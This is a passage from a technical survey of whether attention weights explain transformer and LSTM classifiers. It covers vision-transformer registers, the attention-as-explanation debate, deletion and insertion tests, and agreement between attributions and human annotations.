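On the three specialised datasets, one high-norm patch is almost as informative as the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. This resembles the relay model. Information about a bird can collect at a patch of sky, and the class token can read it there. A heat map of the class token's attention would then highlight the sky, even if the sky's pixels had no effect on the classification.

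Rollout can trace a high-norm patch back to its sources, but its fixed mixing ratio is especially inaccurate for such patches. Each layer adds its update to the state without rescaling, so an update of length 10 is a fifth as long as an ordinary state of length 50 but a fiftieth as long as a high-norm state of length 500. Rollout gives the update half the weight in both cases. It would therefore attribute much of the patch's content to whatever the patch attended to in the last few layers, although most of that content may have arrived around the middle of the model.

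Registers give the model another place to store this information. They are extra tokens with learned starting values that pass through every layer alongside the patches, but the model discards their final states. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. Darcet and colleagues found that one register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps, and they used four in their other experiments.

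Adding registers hardly changed image classification. Accuracy from frozen features stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labelled images, and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. The gains were much larger for a method that locates objects from patch features. On one dataset, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, though it fell slightly with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Registers thus mainly make the patches represent their own locations again.

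High-norm patches may not explain the drift that Im and colleagues observed in DeiT-Tiny. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had such patches, although DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had them at base size. A simple first test would be to measure the norms of DeiT-Tiny's patch states, but the result would depend on the threshold for a high norm. Darcet and colleagues used a fixed threshold that separated two visible groups in DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has outliers, whether or not they form a separate group.

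*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) makes an existing model behave as if it had registers, without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that create the high-norm patches. Researchers can then compare attention in the same classifier before and after the change.

A cleaner attention map over the patches can still omit part of the route to the class token. If the token gives 40% of its attention to registers, 50% to patches and 10% to itself, a heat map that shows only the patches, with their weights scaled to total 100%, leaves out the information arriving through the registers. Measurements of routing depth in such a model should count the registers as other tokens and trace their content back to the patches it came from.

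## What attention weights can and cannot explain

A heat map of the classification token's attention is the explanation of an encoder's answer that requires the least extra computation, because the model computes the weights in a single run. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether such a map explains anything. The dispute began with recurrent classifiers, which have a single layer of attention, and only some of the findings apply to an encoder with 12 layers.

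### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and carries information along as it reads. The LSTM produces one hidden state $h_j$ per word. An attention layer averages these states, and an output layer with weights $\theta$ turns the average into a score:

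$$y=\theta\cdot\sum_j\alpha_jh_j=\sum_j\alpha_js_j,\qquad s_j=\theta\cdot h_j .$$

Here $s_j$ is the score that the output layer would give to the state of word $j$ alone.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages for one class of each dataset. The middle column is for a model that replaces the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately.

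| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no LSTM | Attention and deleting a word, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AG News (two topics) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two sports) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A $\tau$ of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to this measure. But the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and word deletion, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

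For the second property, they searched for alternative weights, one text at a time. They measured the change in prediction by total variation distance (TVD) and the difference in attention by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac12\sum_c|\hat y_c-\hat y'_c|,\qquad \mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\frac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha'\,\|\,\bar\alpha),\qquad \bar\alpha=\frac{\alpha+\alpha'}2 ,$$

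where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JSD is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. The search maximised JSD while keeping TVD within 0.01, and for many texts it came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet both gave the same prediction. Positive cases in a diabetes dataset were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical notes settle the diagnosis.

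### Alternatives that a whole model can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but object to the search for alternative attention weights. In binary classification, those weights only have to sum to 1 and give the right $y$, which is a single number. For an average IMDB review of 179 words, that is two equations in 179 unknowns, so other solutions are unsurprising. In a trained model, the weights for each text can't be set independently, because one set of parameters has to produce the attention for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

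They therefore trained a second complete model to copy the first model's predictions while attending differently, using the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the second model only copies predictions. The table compares this with $\lambda=0.001$.

| Dataset | F1, $\lambda=0$ | F1, $\lambda=0.001$ | TVD, $\lambda=0$ | TVD, $\lambda=0.001$ | JSD, $\lambda=0$ | JSD, $\lambda=0.001$ |
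|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.615 |
| SST | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.623 |
| Anemia | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.576 |
| Diabetes | 0.779 | 0.690 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.098 | 0.646 |

On the two film-review datasets, a complete model learned nearly opposite attention with almost no loss in performance. This supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative attention patterns exist, but find that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search greatly exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

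"Attention is not not Explanation" also defends attention by testing whether its weights are useful to another model. The paper trains a simple classifier that sees each word without context and must use fixed weights for the words. On IMDB, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 with weights from an ordinary LSTM's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to copy the LSTM's predictions using different attention. Ordinary attention therefore tends to mark words that are informative by themselves.

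Like a probe, this test measures what another classifier can use, so the low score of 0.700 doesn't show that the copying model's attention weights are wrong about how that model works. The model's LSTM could carry the sentiment of "brilliant" into its state at the next word, "and", and the model could then attend to that state. The weights would correctly identify the state the model uses, but they wouldn't help a classifier that sees only the word "and".

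Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so they dropped that dataset as unsuitable for their tests. BERT can behave similarly. Kovaleva and colleagues found that giving every token equal weight in any single layer barely reduced performance on MNLI and QNLI. One layer's attention pattern is therefore a poor explanation of the model's answer, even if the model needs the layers together.

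How easily attention can vary depends on the task and on training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, on question answering and inference between sentences, the copying method failed to produce different attention. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), a variant trained with masked-word prediction copied the predictions less accurately at the same difference in attention, on all datasets but one. BERT's pretraining includes masked-word prediction, but this result comes from recurrent models and may not hold for BERT.

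### Large weights with no effect, and small weights that matter

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Larger weights had larger effects in some respects, but gradients often predicted the effects better than weight size did. They call attention a noisy indicator of importance.

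The formula for $y$ shows how this can happen. If an experimenter removes word $j$ from the average and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the score changes by

$$\Delta y=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(y-s_j).$$

Suppose a review's score is the average of its words' scores $s$, weighted by attention. "Film" has a weight of 0.6 and $s=2$, "superb" has a weight of 0.3 and $s=5$, and "slow" has a weight of 0.1 and $s=-7$, so the review scores 2. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 after a word is removed, removing "film" leaves the score unchanged because its $s$ equals the average, even though it has most of the weight. Removing "slow" raises the score to 3.

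Training can also produce a model whose attention weights don't show which words it uses. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still demonstrably relying on them. In a recurrent model, the LSTM can carry a word's content to a neighbouring position, where attention picks it up. An encoder's lower layers could do the same. In the relay model, the classification token never has to attend to "not", because the representation of "good" already includes its content. A heat map of the classification token's attention omits this step, which is visible in the attention from "good" to "not" in layer 3.

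Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency for identifying which inputs mattered, because it traces the class score back to the input embeddings along every path, whereas an attention weight refers to a state partway through the model. This argument is sound, but saliency has its own faults, such as gradients near zero when the score has saturated. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as ground truth either. The preference for saliency matters less for questions about depth, because input saliency is not tied to a particular layer as attention weights are.

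### From one attention layer to twelve

As Bastings and Filippova point out, most of this debate concerns LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. In those classifiers, words exchange information before attention is applied, whereas in an encoder they exchange it only through attention, so the weights of all layers together cover every route that information can take between words. The LSTM classifier's output layer also receives only the attention average, while a head in an encoder adds to a state that the residual connection preserves. Shuffling one layer's weights should therefore do less damage in an encoder, so a small effect there is weaker evidence that attention is uninformative.

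Mixed hidden states are as much a problem for interpreting attention in transformers as in LSTMs. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention fails to explain the role of individual words because each LSTM state may depend on the whole text. When they remove the LSTM, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on 20 Newsgroups rises from 0.08 to 0.65. BERT mixes information between tokens in all 12 layers. At the average mixing ratio of 18.8%, the residual path alone would preserve about a tenth of a token's original content after 11 layers.

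#### Weights that the output does not determine

In a long input, a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights. A head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers for each token. Another set of weights that gives the same output must reproduce those numbers and sum to 1, which makes 65 equations. With 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent ways without changing the output, and with 512 tokens, in at least 447. Softmax weights are all above zero, so small enough changes never make a weight negative. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner and colleagues) raised this problem for transformers. Most single sentences have fewer than 65 tokens, and for them the output usually does determine the weights.

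Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, since the model's queries and keys produce one set of weights and may be unable to produce the others. But the ambiguity still affects claims about what entered the classification token. Suppose values are single numbers: 2 for "good", 0 for "film" and 1 for the classification token. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The classification token's new state is the same in both cases, but the other tokens receive 80% of the weight in the first and 20% in the second. Measuring the lengths of the weighted value vectors doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the other tokens' share of the total length also falls from 80% to 20%.

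Probes and state swaps avoid this problem, since they depend only on the resulting state.

#### Attention parked on special tokens

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and in BERT much of the weight then goes to the separator token. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* likewise notes that the highest raw attention weights are often on delimiters and function words.

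Many heat maps leave out special tokens and rescale the remaining weights, which can magnify heads that do almost nothing. Suppose one head gives the separator 0.96, "film" 0.03 and "good" 0.01, and another gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the heads and then dropping the separator gives "good" 80% of the remaining weight. Rescaling each head before averaging gives it only 54%, because the first head, which is nearly idle, now counts as much as the second.

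Dropping the separator can also hide a real route, such as the backup in the relay model. Leaving out registers can do the same in a vision transformer. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish an idle head from one that collects stored content, but examining the value vectors, or removing them in an experiment, can show which it is.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests work like Hou and Castanon's hiding and revealing tests, but usually track the probability of the predicted class instead of accuracy. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses both tests, where a good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. A sufficiency test keeps only the highest-ranked parts of the input.

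The paper defends rollout as a "native" explanation, arguing that a method should be more faithful the more directly it uses the model's own operations. Rollout is computed from the attention matrices that carry information to the class token. In the main experiment, models classified maps of defects on silicon wafers. A small 12-layer vision transformer explained by rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for three other networks explained by Grad-CAM. These scores come from different models as well as different methods, so comparisons within the vision transformer are more informative.

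| Ranking of pixels for the vision transformer | Wafer maps, trained from scratch | Product photographs, pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Class-token attention, last layer | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

RISE treats the model as a black box. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each pixel by the class probability when that pixel is visible. On both datasets, RISE beat rollout, and rollout beat last-layer attention. Following the model's routing closely therefore does not guarantee the most faithful ranking.

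The ranking also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When blurring was used instead of zeros, rollout's score on the wafer maps rose from 0.221 to 0.693 for the one trained model tested, while the best Grad-CAM network scored 0.559. The researchers suggest that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it visible for the classifier to stay confident. Zero is a natural replacement in wafer maps because it means background, but text has no such neutral value. Masking a token, replacing it with padding and removing it each give BERT a different input.

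Deletion tests are uninformative for some classes, however the pixels are ranked. Every method had its worst or nearly worst result on wafers without defects, with scores from 0.593 to 0.873. Deleting pixels can remove a defect but is unlikely to create one, so the prediction "no defect" usually stays the same. The product photographs may have the opposite problem. The test used only defective items, and a photograph with blacked-out areas may still look defective. This could explain why even RISE scored as badly as 0.938 on one network, and may partly explain rollout's weak result on the fine-tuned transformer. The researchers instead attribute rollout's result to pretrained attention, which they suggest only partially matches the fine-tuned decision.

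Combinations of words cause further problems in text. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", deleting either word may not change the prediction because the other remains. Sufficiency tests can also mislead, since keeping only "good" from "The film was not good" produces a confident positive prediction that reveals little about how the model reached the negative one. An insertion test can also give any ranking a high score if the model already assigns the predicted class to an empty input.

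### Agreement with people

The media-bias study compares attributions with the words that experts marked as biased in news sentences. It uses AUROC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column comes from a separate intervention. The researchers masked the marked words, which reduced the difference in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences. They then restored the original outputs of the 30 most influential attention heads and measured how much of the original difference this recovered.

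| Model | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times attention | Recovered by 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 | 57% |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 | 92% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 | 29% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 | 7% |

Attention and rollout score close to chance, and rollout on RoBERTa-base scores below it. The standard deviations are large, at about 0.2 to 0.3. If they describe variation between the roughly 200 biased test sentences, the averages have standard errors of about 0.02, so the advantage of gradient-weighted attention is real for most of the models. The task is hard for any method because experts marked, on average, fewer than two of the roughly 31 tokens in each biased sentence.

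A faithful attribution can have a low AUROC. If the classifier relies on a politician's name, a faithful attribution highlights the name and disagrees with the experts. RoBERTa-base fits this distinction, with the highest AUROC but a low recovery rate (last column). The comparison includes too few models to establish how agreement and recovery are related. The 92% for BERT-large is also unreliable, because the original difference in that model was only 0.016.

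The researchers also tried to make attention more plausible by penalizing differences between the classification token's last-layer attention and the experts' marks. In both BERT models, this attention then agreed less with the experts on test sentences (0.476 for BERT-base and 0.487 for BERT-large). One reason may be that the penalty rescales each sentence's weights so that the largest is 1, then compares them with marks that are almost all 0. A single spike on the separator already gives a small penalty, so moving the spike can't reduce the penalty much.

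Plausible attention can still be useful to a reader. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) asked employees of a data science consultancy to label film reviews by sentiment or texts by film genre. Shades of blue marked the words that an attribution ranked highly. One attribution was the classification token's attention in the last layer of a six-layer DistilBERT, averaged over heads. The others were LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the text; SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and a random colouring.

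| Experiment | Time, attention | Time, random | Accuracy, attention | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sentiment) | 10.52 s | 11.21 s | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| 2 (genre) | 9.13 s | 8.79 s | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 (genre) | 10.85 s | 12.28 s | 85.9% | 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention colouring than with random colouring in the first and third experiments, but not in the second. Attention colouring performed about as well as LIME and SHAP. The number of participants is unclear because the protocol description gives 50, 25 and 25 for the three experiments, while the results section gives 100, 50 and 50.

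The experiment used only texts that the model had classified correctly, and any colouring that helped people find the class would have scored well. A list of common sentiment words might have done as well in the first experiment without any information about the model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it, using tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They concluded that attention is unsuitable as an explanation. The two results need not conflict, because labelling speed and trust in a model are different outcomes. Neither result measures faithfulness.

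### One ranking, several possible depths

Deletion and insertion tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so even a perfect score would not show in which layer the decision forms. The relay model and the collecting model differ in routing depth, readable depth and causal depth. If they gave the same class probabilities for every possible input, any ranking of words, such as "not", "good", "film", would have the same deletion and insertion curves in both models and would score as equally faithful to both.

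The same limitation applies to rollout's advantage over last-layer attention in the wafer experiment. The researchers attribute about 52% of the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM to combining all the layers. The improvement suggests that information had mixed across patches by the last layer, but this mixing could have happened long before or long after the model determined the class.

Attention weights can support a narrower claim about depth, which is that little content took a direct route in a particular layer. In the notation used for value vectors,

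$$\|z_{0\leftarrow j}\|\le\sum_h\alpha^h_{0j}\,\|f^h(x_j)\| .$$

If all 12 heads in layer 9 give "good" a weight below 0.001, and none of its transformed vectors is longer than 13, the position of "good" adds a vector no longer than 0.16 to the classification token. This is less than 1% of the length of the token's state if that state has length 20. Unless later layers amplify the added vector, the classification information did not pass directly from "good" to the classification token in that layer. It may have arrived through another token or in another layer.
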